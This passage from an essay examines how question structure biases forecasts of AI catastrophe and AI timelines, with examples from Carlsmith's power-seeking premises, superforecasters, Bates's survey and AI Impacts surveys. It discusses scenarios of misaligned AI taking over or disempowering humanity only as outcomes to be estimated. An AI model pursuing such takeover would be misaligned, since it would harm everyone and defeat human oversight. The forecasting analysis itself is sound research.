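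In these experiments, each person gave a single probability for the whole list, whereas the causes-of-death study added up separate probabilities. Questions about AI catastrophe could produce either effect. If someone asks about "engineered nanomachines, mass hypnosis or any other way in which AI could take over", the answer may well be lower than if they ask about "an AI takeover". If they instead ask for a separate probability for each route and add them up, the total will probably be higher.

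### Equal shares

People also tend to spread probability evenly over the categories they are shown. With *K* categories, someone who knows nothing about them might reasonably give each a probability of 1/*K*. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, argue that people start from these equal shares even when they know something about the categories, and then adjust too little. People's answers therefore depend on how the analyst divided the possibilities, an effect called partition dependence.

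In five studies covering both separate events and quantities on a continuous scale, Fox and Clemen found that people's probability estimates depended on how the possibilities were divided. The effect was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but top experts in decision analysis, whose work includes designing probability questions for other people, showed it too.

A question's wording can suggest categories without listing them. In 2003 Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich used two wordings of a question about the weather. One asked whether Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the week, which suggests two possibilities, yes and no. The other asked whether the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. People gave higher probabilities with the first wording. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated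 these experiments and mostly found the same pattern, but with weaker effects. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. In two studies reported in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people still leaned towards equal shares when they gave a lower and an upper probability rather than a single one.

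A simple model of the effect treats each answer as a mixture of what a person believes and an equal share, as in Clemen and Ulu's *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*:

stated probability = (1 − *w*) × belief + *w*/*K*

Here *w* is the weight on equal shares. A forecaster who believes the risk of catastrophe is 5%, and has a *w* of 20%, will give these answers:

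| Categories she sees | Stated risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One catastrophe, four good outcomes | 8% |
| One catastrophe, one good outcome | 14% |
| Four catastrophes, one good outcome | 20% |

The categories alone change her answer by a factor of 2.5. The 20% weight is made up, and a forecaster who has thought about AI for years may have a much smaller one.

Fox and Clemen connect their results to the fault-tree experiment, and equal shares probably explain part of it, but they can't explain all of it. Students with the full diagram gave mischief only 5.1%, when an equal share of seven categories would be 14.3%. The weight on equal shares therefore can't have been more than about 36%, because a higher weight would have produced a higher answer even if the students' belief was zero. With that weight, and the same beliefs in both groups, the model predicts 35% for "other" on the first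 pruned diagram. The students gave it 14%, less than an equal share of 25%, so they must also have discounted it because its contents weren't listed.

### Experts who imagine scenarios

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes experiments in which experts considered the possible futures of countries such as Canada and Japan. When the experts broke broad outcomes into more specific scenarios and thought through how each could happen, they found more and more of the scenarios plausible. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes then added up to more than one.

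Tetlock sorted his experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. The foxes were generally better forecasters, but they were more susceptible to this effect, presumably because they readily see how things could turn out differently and so find more scenarios believable.

Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow found a similar effect in judgements about the past. They asked experts how likely the Cuban missile crisis had been, at various points, to end worse than it did. Experts who first broke the worse endings down into more specific ones judged a worse ending more likely.

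A forecaster who lists only routes to catastrophe can't catch the mistake by checking that the probabilities add up to 100%, because that check requires probabilities for every possible future.

### Judging a conjunction directly

People tend to overestimate the probability of an event with many requirements when they judge it as a whole, whereas multiplying the probabilities of its stages is alleged to make the estimate too low.

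In 1973 Maya Bar-Hillel let people choose which of two events to bet on. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) discuss her results in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*. The events were draws from bags of coloured marbles, and people knew what was in each bag:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Seven red marbles in seven draws, from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
| One red marble in one draw, from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
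| At least one red marble in seven draws, from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Most people preferred the first event to the second and the second to the third, choosing the less likely event both times. Tversky and Kahneman explained this by suggesting that people start from the probability of a single draw and don't adjust it enough. Their estimates are then too high for seven reds in a row, where they start from 90%, and too low for at least one red, where they start from 10%. Tversky and Kahneman thought this would make people too optimistic about plans that need many steps to succeed, and too relaxed about complex systems that fail if any one part does.

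People sometimes go further and judge a conjunction to be more likely than one of its parts, which it can't be. In a well-known example, people read about Linda, who is outspoken and studied philosophy, and more than 85% of them ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people also very commonly judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of its parts. Their results suggest that people do something like averaging the two probabilities. An average can't be lower than the less likely part or higher than the more likely one, so it is too high for "A and B" and too low for "A or B".

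Professional forecasters make the same kind of mistake. At a conference in 1982, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The typical answers were 0.14% for the first and 0.47% for the second, although the second event is a special case of the first. The invasion gave the second group a reason for the break that the first group may not have thought of.

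This is consistent with the claim that multiplying stages gives estimates that are too low. Bar-Hillel's participants knew the probability of each draw and made their mistake when combining the draws. A forecaster who multiplies stages combines them by arithmetic, so her mistakes are in the stage probabilities. For example, if a catastrophe requires seven stages, each with a true probability of 90% given the earlier ones, the true risk is 48%. If she estimates the risk directly by starting from 90% and adjusting only halfway to the right answer, she gets 69%. If she estimates each stage separately and gives 82% instead of 90% because of the one-fifth habit, she gets 0.82⁷, or 25%. One person can make both mistakes, and her two estimates then differ by a factor of 2.8 even though her beliefs about AI are the same.

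The errors reverse for a list of alternative routes. A direct estimate of the chance that at least one will happen tends to be too low, while separate estimates of each route tend to add up to too much.

### Attention or noise

In most of these explanations, attention leads people to give more weight to what they can see or have just imagined, and less to whatever is inside a broad category. The alternative is the noisy-memory model described earlier, in which people misread a small share, *d*, of the cases they remember. *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2016) applies the model's formula for the average estimate, (1 − 2*d*)*P* + *d*, to conjunctions and disjunctions too.

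The formula explains why separately judged parts add up to too much. Each part includes an extra *d*, so the sum of *n* parts exceeds a single estimate of the whole by (*n* − 1) × *d*. In the causes-of-death study, three parts exceeded the whole by 15 points for natural causes and 21 points for unnatural ones, which would make *d* 7.5 and 10.5 points. Those values are reasonably close for a model with only one adjustable number.

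It also makes a less obvious prediction. In probability theory,

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

According to the model, all four estimates are biased, but the biases cancel, so the average result is still zero. Costello and Watts found values very close to zero in their experiments. A rival theory, in which people take a weighted average of the two probabilities, makes the same prediction, so this finding doesn't show which theory is correct.

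The rate at which people rank a conjunction above one of its parts is more informative. In one set of experiments, this rate varied from about 10% of answers, when both parts were unlikely, to 85%, when one was unlikely and the other likely. The averaging theory implies a rate of at least 50% for almost any pair of events. The original noise model implies a rate of at most 50%, because people make the error only when random variation pushes their estimate for the conjunction above their estimate for the part. Costello and Watts get higher rates by allowing more noise in judgements of conjunctions than of single events. That is plausible, but it makes the theory more flexible and therefore harder to test.

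Noise explains other results less well. When answers must add up to 100%, noise works much like a pull towards equal shares, so it doesn't fully explain the pruned diagrams either, for the same reason. It doesn't predict that untypical examples will lower an estimate. Nor does it explain Bar-Hillel's bets, since noise moves a probability of 48% towards 50% but not past it, though her participants knew the contents of the bags and didn't need to search their memories. Both explanations are probably partly right. Attention is needed to explain the effects of leaving things out, and noise is a simpler explanation of why separate estimates add up to too much.

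The noise and attention explanations both predict too high a total for a long list of routes to disaster. With noise, every additional route adds another *d*, however unlikely the route is, which matters a great deal for rare events. If ten separate routes each have a true probability of 0.5%, the total risk is 5%. With a *d* of only 1%, the average estimate for each route will be 1.49%, and the sum will be 14.9%, while a direct estimate of the whole would average 5.9%. If attention is the cause, the excess should stop growing once the list includes everything a forecaster tends to forget, and adding far-fetched routes should do little.

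The two explanations differ more for a long chain of stages. Noise makes the product too low if most of the stages are likely, but too high if most are unlikely. If three stages each have a true probability of 30%, the correct product is 2.7%, but a forecaster with a *d* of 10% will get 3.9%. Attention could lower the product in both cases, because asking about each stage prompts her to think of ways that stage might fail, which in effect unpacks survival. But attention could also raise the product if she reads the stages as a story, because each stage may make the next easier to believe, as the invasion of Poland seems to have done for the break in relations. We can get a clear prediction from the attention account only if we know what she is attending to.

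### Experts and events without precedent

Much of this evidence comes from students, but experts have shown most of the same effects. These experts include the mechanics, doctors, decision analysts and political experts, as well as people who plan searches. In a 2012 experiment, 32 men with experience of planning searches judged where a missing person might be. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that he was outside it.

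In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased when a fault tree had branches missing, though they still didn't adjust enough for the omissions. A mechanic who has seen hundreds of cars that wouldn't start can notice that a diagram leaves out the ignition. AI researchers know a lot about how AI systems work, but they have no experience of AI catastrophes. It's unclear whether knowing how a system works protects people from these biases, or whether they need to have seen it fail. If experience is necessary, experts on AI risk may do little better than the students.

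Other differences suggest that structure may have less effect on published estimates than on answers in these experiments. People in the experiments usually answered within minutes and saw only one version of the question. Carlsmith spent far longer on his estimate and compared several versions, which gave him a chance to notice inconsistencies. A forecaster who knows about subadditivity can also check whether her probabilities for the separate routes add up to more than the probability she would give the outcome as a whole. The size of a laboratory effect is therefore a poor guide to how far structure moved a particular published estimate. Surveys in which AI researchers answer the same question in different wordings are a closer match.

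Most of the experiments had people divide up possibilities, add separate estimates, or judge a whole event at once. None had people give a conditional probability for each stage of an unprecedented event and then compared the product with a known answer. The experiments therefore provide much more direct evidence that long lists of routes inflate a total than they do for the multiple-stage fallacy.

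## AI catastrophe estimates made under more than one structure

A few AI forecasting projects come close to the missing experiment. Their organisers asked people for the separate parts of a risk estimate as well as the total, or put different versions of a question to similar people. Nobody knows the correct answers, so these projects can't show which method is more accurate, but they show where the methods disagree and often why. Most of the estimates date from 2021 to 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since, so they are now better evidence of how people use decompositions than of how large the risk is.

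### Carlsmith's reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to comment on Carlsmith's report and give their own credences for its six premises. Carlsmith published the answers in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, next to each reviewer's overall probability of catastrophe by 2070. The overall probability didn't have to equal the product of the six credences, so multiplying them provides a check on it. Nine of the twelve reviewers gave a number for all six premises.

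| Reviewer | Product of the six credences | Stated overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 11% | 12% |
| Nanda | 9.0% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2.3% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.52% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 0.41% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 0.000022% | 0.00002% |

The other three don't contradict themselves either. Soares used the three-premise version, and his overall estimate was higher than the 77% he would get by multiplying his probabilities for the premises. Wallace skipped the last premise, and his probabilities for the other five multiply to 1.7%, while his stated overall estimate was 2%. An anonymous computer scientist gave several answers only as upper or lower limits, which are compatible with the stated overall risk of below 0.001%.

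Eight of the nine pairs in the table match closely, but this is weak evidence that the format doesn't distort people's estimates. Most of these reviewers probably got their overall figure by multiplying. Lifland's answers are a good example. He made his complaint about Carlsmith's framing in *Eli’s review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, yet his overall figure of 30% is exactly the product of his six credences, with nothing added to correct for the bias. (His separate estimate for any existential catastrophe involving AI was higher, at 35–40%.)

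Daniel Kokotajlo's total is 1.5 times the product of his six credences, and he probably gave the higher total on purpose. Four of the credences are 90% or more, which leaves them little room to vary upwards, whereas a gap of this size could easily be noise if all six were middling guesses. He also had a reason to give a higher total, because his objections to the report included the multiple-stage fallacy.

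It is hard to reach 65% by adjusting Kokotajlo's credences in the six premises. His lowest was 75%, for safe systems being much harder to build, and raising it to 100% would bring the product to only 58%. If he kept his 77% for feasibility, the other five would have to average about 97%. The alternative is that 21 percentage points of risk come from futures in which at least one of the premises is false. Some of those points may belong to AI disasters that Carlsmith never meant to cover, and that part of the gap would not be a real inconsistency. The rest would mean that Kokotajlo's six credences don't express his whole view.

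The reviewers' overall figures run from 0.00002% to above 77%, a factor of nearly four million. This range has little to do with structure, because almost everyone answered the same six questions. Two of David Thorstad's answers explain most of the gap between his figure and the others. He gave a 0.1% probability to safe systems being much harder to build and 0.5% to humanity's disempowerment. If he had given 100% to both, his overall figure would have been 4.4%.

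### Good Judgment's superforecasters

The company Good Judgment put the same questions to superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, under a $231,000 contract that Open Philanthropy recommended. In September 2022, 21 of them, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, answered on their own. They then discussed the questions as a team, more superforecasters joined, and everyone could update their answers a final time in May 2023. Carlsmith describes the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

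The survey included a new question about the multiple-stage fallacy: did the product of each forecaster's premise probabilities differ significantly from the probability they would have given directly to a catastrophe in which all six premises are true, and if so, in which direction? Carlsmith's summary doesn't tally the replies, but for 14 of the 21 forecasters, the stated overall risk is consistent with the product, allowing for rounding. As with Carlsmith's reviewers, many of them had probably just multiplied their premise probabilities to get the overall risk.

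Three other forecasters' totals are hard to check. One forecaster left a question blank, one gave a total of "20% or around 0%", and one gave separate forecasts for two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged those forecasts. Four forecasters clearly gave totals that differ from the products of their answers.

| Forecaster | Product of the six answers | Stated overall risk |
|---|---|---|
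| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

All three gaps (the first two are factors of about 700 and 37) may come from forecasters misreading the question. AI expert 4 gave 5% both as an overall probability and for the fifth premise, and AI expert 9 gave 15% for both. They may have repeated their probability of disempowerment *given the earlier premises* when they were meant to give an overall probability. The forecaster who answered "20% or around 0%" had likewise given 20% for the sixth premise. These are round numbers, so the matches could be chance. But if the forecasters did misread the question, the gaps are not evidence of what they believed.

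That leaves two modest gaps in opposite directions. Non-expert 1's total is higher than the product, as critics of long chains would predict, and non-expert 6's is lower. Two people are too few to show whether chains bias estimates downwards. A survey could test this much better by asking for the total before the six numbers to be multiplied.

### Medians that don't multiply

Carlsmith also reports the group's median answers, and here another apparent contradiction turns up. The table sets them beside his own 2021 figures.

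| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | 21 forecasters alone, September 2022 | Team, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible to build | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe systems much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Humanity disempowered | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of these six figures | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
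| Stated overall risk | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The team's overall figure of 1% is about five times the product of its medians, and the first five medians multiply to only 0.5%. If one person gave these numbers, she would be rating all six premises together as more likely to be true than the first five, which is impossible.

But no one person gave them. The median forecaster on one premise may be near the top of the group on the next. Suppose three people estimate the two parts of a risk:

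| | First part | Second part | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Ben | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Cara | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 9% |

All three are coherent, and the median of their products is 9%, but multiplying the two medians gives 4%. Multiplying the medians can also give too high a figure. If Cara changes both her answers to 50%, her product and the product of the medians both rise to 25%, while the median of the three products stays at 9%.

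The product of the superforecasters' median answers to the premises was three times their median estimate of overall risk in September 2022, but only a fifth of that estimate by May 2023. The individual answers from 2022 allow a cleaner comparison. Twenty forecasters gave a number for every premise, and the median of their twenty products is 0.14%, about a sixth of the 0.9% that comes from multiplying the medians. For the nine Carlsmith reviewers who gave complete answers, the median product is also lower, at 3.5% compared with the 9.6% that comes from multiplying their median credences.

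Multiplying medians gave the higher figure in both groups because different people were sceptical about different premises. One superforecaster gave only 9% to APS systems becoming feasible, and another gave 0.001% to a trillion dollars of damage. A single very low answer hardly moves the median for its premise, but it makes that person's product very low. A group whose members each doubt a different premise can therefore have a moderate median for every premise and a very low median product.

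Carlsmith reports only the medians for May 2023, the final round, so readers can't repeat this check there. The gap between 0.2% and 1% can arise without anyone contradicting themselves, but it is still a reason to distrust any group estimate made by multiplying medians.

The columns show that the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagreed mainly over whether power-seeking AI would do great damage and whether people could then stop it. The team was more worried than he was on the first three premises, where its medians multiply to 42% against his 21%. On the last three, its medians multiply to 0.5% against his 25%. Carlsmith was less inclined to defer to the team on the final premise because he thinks it is largely a question of philosophy or ethics rather than forecasting. Even with his 95% in place of the team's 40% there, the product of all six premises would be only 0.5%.

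### Risk by 2070 and by 2200

The superforecasters also answered separate questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across a broad range of tasks. In May 2023 their median probability that AGI would exist by 2070 was 40%. If it did, their median probability that loss of control over it would cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200 was 6%. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, compared with 1% from the questions about power-seeking AI.

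These are medians again, so 2.4% may not be anyone's estimate. Even if one person had given all three numbers, they could be consistent, because the AGI questions allow another 130 years for the catastrophe to happen. Someone might put 1% on a catastrophe by 2070 and another 1.4% on a later one in a world that already had AGI by 2070. The 2.4% also leaves out futures in which AGI arrives after 2070, so that person's full estimate for a catastrophe by 2200 should be higher.

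A second comparison shows a larger discrepancy, but its two estimates differ in their conditions as well as their deadlines. Dividing 1% by the 80% chance of feasible APS systems gives a risk of 1.25% if such systems become feasible, about a fifth of the 6% for AGI. APS systems need to outperform people only at some powerful tasks, so they could exist well before AGI does. If the whole 1% risk by 2070 falls in the 40% of futures with AGI, the risk by 2070 in those futures is 2.5%, which leaves 3.5 percentage points for the period from then to 2200. Carlsmith accepts that 80% for APS systems and 40% for AGI are technically compatible, but he isn't sure that the difference in definitions justifies such a large gap.

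So the AGI questions don't reveal a contradiction. To look for one, Good Judgment would need to ask the same forecasters about loss of control by 2070, which would remove the largest difference between the two sets of questions.

### One survey, five answers

In 2022 Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Bates asked them how likely an out-of-control AGI was to cause a catastrophe, assuming that someone invents AGI. Respondents estimated this probability directly and also estimated six parts of it, which Bates adapted from Carlsmith's premises. Bates removed feasibility, because the question assumed it, and added the chance that nobody deliberately orders the AGI to do something catastrophic.

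Bates mostly combined people's answers with the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. To average *n* forecasts this way, you multiply their odds, take the *n*th root and convert the result back to a probability. With that method and others, Bates got very different figures from the same survey:

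| How the answers were combined | Risk |
|---|---|
| Direct estimates, averaged by odds | 23.2% |
| Each part averaged by odds, then the six averages multiplied | 18.7% |
| Each part averaged in the ordinary way, then the six averages multiplied | 9.7% |
| Each person's six parts multiplied, then the products averaged by odds | 2.3% |
| Answers from different people mixed at random and multiplied, then averaged by odds | 1.6% |

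Bates compared the first two figures and concluded that people's answers were quite consistent. The gap is also fairly small among the self-described experts, whose direct estimates average 39.1% and whose average estimates for the parts multiply to 29.6%. But multiplying averages, like multiplying medians, can hide disagreement between each person's own two estimates.

The fourth figure, which Bates calculated later for a reader, is a fairer comparison with the first because both average one estimate per person by the same method. The two differ by a factor of ten. If each person's component estimates had multiplied to their direct estimate, the figures would have been equal, apart from the effect of a few missing answers.

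The clearest warning in any of these projects is that at least some respondents must have given parts that multiply to far less than their own direct estimates. According to Bates, almost all of them put the overall risk above 1.6%. Yet ten of the 42 gave at least one part a probability below 10%, and one person did so for four parts, so that person's product can't be higher than 0.01%.

The gap exaggerates how inconsistent a typical respondent was, because an average by odds is very sensitive to tiny probabilities. When Bates removed extreme answers from the random mixtures, the 1.6% rose to about 7%, and the 2.3% would probably rise a good deal too. Bates also admitted that some questions were ambiguous and that respondents differed over what "alignment" meant, so some of them may have estimated slightly different things when they gave a direct estimate and when they estimated the parts.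 The gap alone can't show whether the direct estimates were too high or the estimates of the parts were too low.

### Why mixing answers gave 1.6%

The last figure in the table was the headline result of Bates's essay. To get it, Bates had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each of the six questions separately, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. Bates borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it to study whether we should be surprised to see no alien civilisations.

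The products are very unevenly distributed. If one of the six answers is 5%, the product can't be higher than 5%, whatever the other five are, while an answer of 100% just leaves the product of the other five unchanged. About half of the simulated products were below 3%, although a small share were very high. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and gave 1.6% as the best single estimate.

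Several readers objected to using the geometric mean here. If the 5,000 products describe worlds we might be living in, the law of total probability requires an ordinary average, which was about 9.7%. For example, if there is a 50% chance that the risk is 1% and a 50% chance that it is 49%, the overall risk is 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. Bates's own results show that 1.6% is too low for this purpose, because the risk was 50% or more in around 5% of the simulations, and those cases alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the total.

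The case for the geometric mean of odds is stronger when it is used to combine several forecasters' opinions, and some researchers recommend it as a default for that purpose. But the simulated products aren't anyone's opinions. One product might combine an optimist's estimate for alignment with a pessimist's estimate for disempowerment. The pessimist's estimate assumes that alignment has failed for the reasons a pessimist would expect. In reply to the objections, Bates called the preference for the geometric mean weak and said that the spread of results mattered more than any average.

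Bates used the same answers to the same six questions both times and changed only the method of combining them, so the difference between 18.7% and 1.6% doesn't show that the respondents had inconsistent beliefs. Someone betting on an outcome needs the ordinary average, so under Bates's interpretation the results support a risk estimate of nearly 10%.

### A race between alignment and catastrophe

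Bates later changed the structure itself. Carlsmith's premises don't specify the order of events, except that all the premises must be true by 2070. But it matters whether researchers solve alignment before or after AI gets out of control. Bates therefore used the same survey to build a second model, in which the result depends on which of three outcomes happens first: a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, a complete solution to alignment, or some other disaster, such as a nuclear war or deliberate misuse of AI.

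Bates simulated this race thousands of times, drawing dates at random from the respondents' answers. Bates kept the probability of each step fixed at its ordinary average so that only the timing could change the result. The estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe fell by about a third, from 9.8% without the race to 6.7% with it.

The race makes a difference because the estimated dates vary. The median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how Bates calculated it, and the median date for solving alignment was 2060. A model that uses only the medians therefore always has alignment solved a few years too late. But about a fifth of respondents expected alignment to come first, and a random draw can pair an early date for alignment with a late one for catastrophe. In this model, the risk is also roughly half as large if AGI arrives in 2070 instead of 2024, because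 researchers have longer to work on alignment.

Both versions estimate the same outcome from the same answers, so the disagreement comes from their structures. It would suggest a problem with Carlsmith's structure if respondents ignored timing when they gave their probabilities, but they may have considered it. The survey asked whether aligned systems would *initially* be much harder to build, which left later progress for the following questions. A respondent who gave 57% to permanent disempowerment may already have lowered that figure because researchers might solve alignment in time. Modeling the race would then subtract the same possibility twice.

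The 6.7% also depends on treating alignment as one event that removes all the risk. Bates recognised that alignment might happen in stages, or depend more on money or expertise than on time, and thought Carlsmith's simpler model was better suited to both possibilities. Some of the reduction in risk also comes from simulated futures in which humanity escaped an AI catastrophe only because another disaster came first.

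Bates presented the result as proof that AI forecasters spend too much effort refining numbers and too little questioning structures. The example supports that only modestly, because adding the race changed the estimate by a factor of about 1.5, while the choice of how to combine the survey answers had changed it by a factor of 14.

### Samotsvety's unlike questions

In 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety published several AI risk estimates that are of different things but are easily confused. Eleven members answered each question. The group dropped the highest and lowest answers and averaged the odds from the rest.

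| Event | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over by 2100 | No catastrophe happens before APS systems exist | 25% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe | AGI exists by 2070 | 38% |
| Transformative AI exists by 2100 | No catastrophe happens before it | 81% |
| AGI exists by 2100 | None | 73% |

One writer compared the 25% with the 38% and concluded that takeovers make up about two-thirds of the risk from AI. A reader pointed out that the 38% is conditional on AGI arriving, while the 25% includes futures in which nobody builds such systems. To make the two figures more comparable, the reader divided 25% by the 81% chance of transformative AI, which gives 31%. On that basis, takeovers make up about four-fifths of the risk.

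The remaining gap between 31% and 38% is not a real disagreement, because the 38% figure differs in three ways that should each make it higher. It covers any existential catastrophe that AI causes, including misuse by people, and it has no deadline. It also assumes AGI by 2070, and early AGI may be more dangerous because there is less time to prepare.

The 81% and the 73% also have different conditions. If transformative AI and AGI meant the same thing, the figures would imply a 10% chance that some catastrophe prevents AGI, because 90% × 81% = 73%. Five of the members had not been heavily involved in effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, before they joined Samotsvety. Their figures were 86% and 77%, which also imply about 10%. Anyone who thinks 10% is too high for such a catastrophe has a reason to look further, starting with the definitions of the two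 terms.

Results from the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament could cause the same confusion. Its 88 superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, but only a 0.38% chance that it would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. Either figure could appear in a headline as the superforecasters' estimate of AI catastrophe. The first is nearly six times the second because the second outcome is much worse.

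### A narrower question with a higher answer

The research group AI Impacts has come closer to a controlled experiment in its surveys. In 2022 it asked some machine-learning researchers how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. It asked others how likely it was that human *inability to control* future advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Losing control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the second event can't be more likely than the first. Yet the median answer was 5% for the broad question and 10% for the narrow one.

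AI Impacts got the same two medians in its 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents in total. It added a third version that limited the broad question to the next 100 years, and the median was again 5%.

Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted herself. But because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, the groups should have had similar beliefs. The repeated result is therefore evidence that the wording influenced people's answers. Like the invasion of Poland in the 1982 experiment, a loss of control gives respondents a specific way for the outcome to happen, while a general reference to AI advances leaves them to think of one.

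Some researchers may instead have read the narrow question as asking how likely extinction would be *if* people couldn't control advanced AI. That conditional probability could easily be higher than the overall probability of extinction from AI, and in that case the gap wouldn't mean their answers were inconsistent.

The doubled median also makes the effect of wording look larger than it was. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share of them change their answers. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. Wording mattered, but most of the variation was between researchers who answered the same question.

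### Totals with the parts filled in afterwards

A recent decomposition looks like another test but isn't one. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, split the risk from transformative AI into four probabilities:

- *p*₁, that transformative AI arrives within some chosen period
- *p*₂, that it takes over the most important decisions, if it arrives
- *p*₃, that its goals are misaligned with human flourishing, if it takes over
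- *p*₄, that its goals can't be corrected later, if they are aligned at first

Humanity goes extinct or is permanently disempowered if the AI is misaligned from the start, or if its goals begin well but later go wrong and can't be corrected. The total is

p(doom) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × (*p*₃ + (1 − *p*₃) × *p*₄)

Because a takeover can lead to disaster by two routes, answers near 50% give a higher risk than they would in a chain of four required stages. Four answers of 50% give 19% here, compared with 6% in the chain.

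Growiec and Prettner compare their results with the published estimates of well-known people. Most agree closely, though the four answers of 50% are compared with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's estimate of 20%. But Growiec and Prettner chose the inputs to be consistent with the published totals, and they warn readers not to attribute those inputs to the people named. With four adjustable numbers, the formula can match any total, so the agreement is no evidence that the structure is right or that anyone's beliefs are coherent.

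The inputs chosen for Kokotajlo, 95%, 80%, 80% and 80%, give 73%, close to his published 70%. But when he supplied his own probabilities for Carlsmith's premises, they multiplied to 44%. These results don't contradict each other, because the two sets of questions have different deadlines and definitions, but they do show that matching someone's total is a poor guide to what they would say about the parts.

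People with opposite views can also reach nearly the same total. Someone who answers 50% to all four questions gets almost the same risk as someone who is certain that transformative AI will arrive and gives a 30% chance of takeover, a 30% chance of misalignment and a 50% chance that later errors can't be corrected. The first person thinks the technology may well not arrive in the period, while the second expects it to arrive but stay under human control. As of April 2026, Growiec and Prettner knew of no one who had asked experts for these four probabilities.

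## AI timelines reached by different routes

Forecasters also use different methods to estimate when advanced AI will arrive. These forecasts are easier to check than catastrophe estimates because by late 2026 AI had passed some of the steps they depend on.

### Tasks and occupations

In its 2023 survey of AI researchers, which also produced conflicting medians for extinction, AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, without human help. It asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

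People do their jobs by doing tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation. The researchers' forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the one for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Both questions were only about what would be feasible, so slow adoption by employers shouldn't explain the difference.

The first survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), showed the same gap, as did the 2022 survey. Each date below is the year when the average of the respondents' probability curves reaches 50%.

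| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, but this difference could add 69 years only if researchers expected a very long disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a hard case may, like unpacking, bring to mind a reason for delay that people would otherwise overlook. Some researchers may also have ignored the instructions and estimated when the machines would be adopted, or pictured more physical work when they read "occupation".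 If so, the two groups were partly estimating dates for different events, and that part of the gap isn't a real disagreement.

The form of the question also affected the answers. Half of the respondents gave the probability that machines would reach a milestone within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Both sets of answers describe the same kind of curve, so they should agree on average. But for the milestone of machines doing every task, the 50% point was 34 years away (2057) when people supplied probabilities and 17 years away (2040) when they supplied years. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they weighted them equally, and the published date of 2047 depends on that choice. One possible explanation for the gap is that people shown 10, 20 and 50 years spread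 their probability across all of those periods, as in the experiments on partition dependence.

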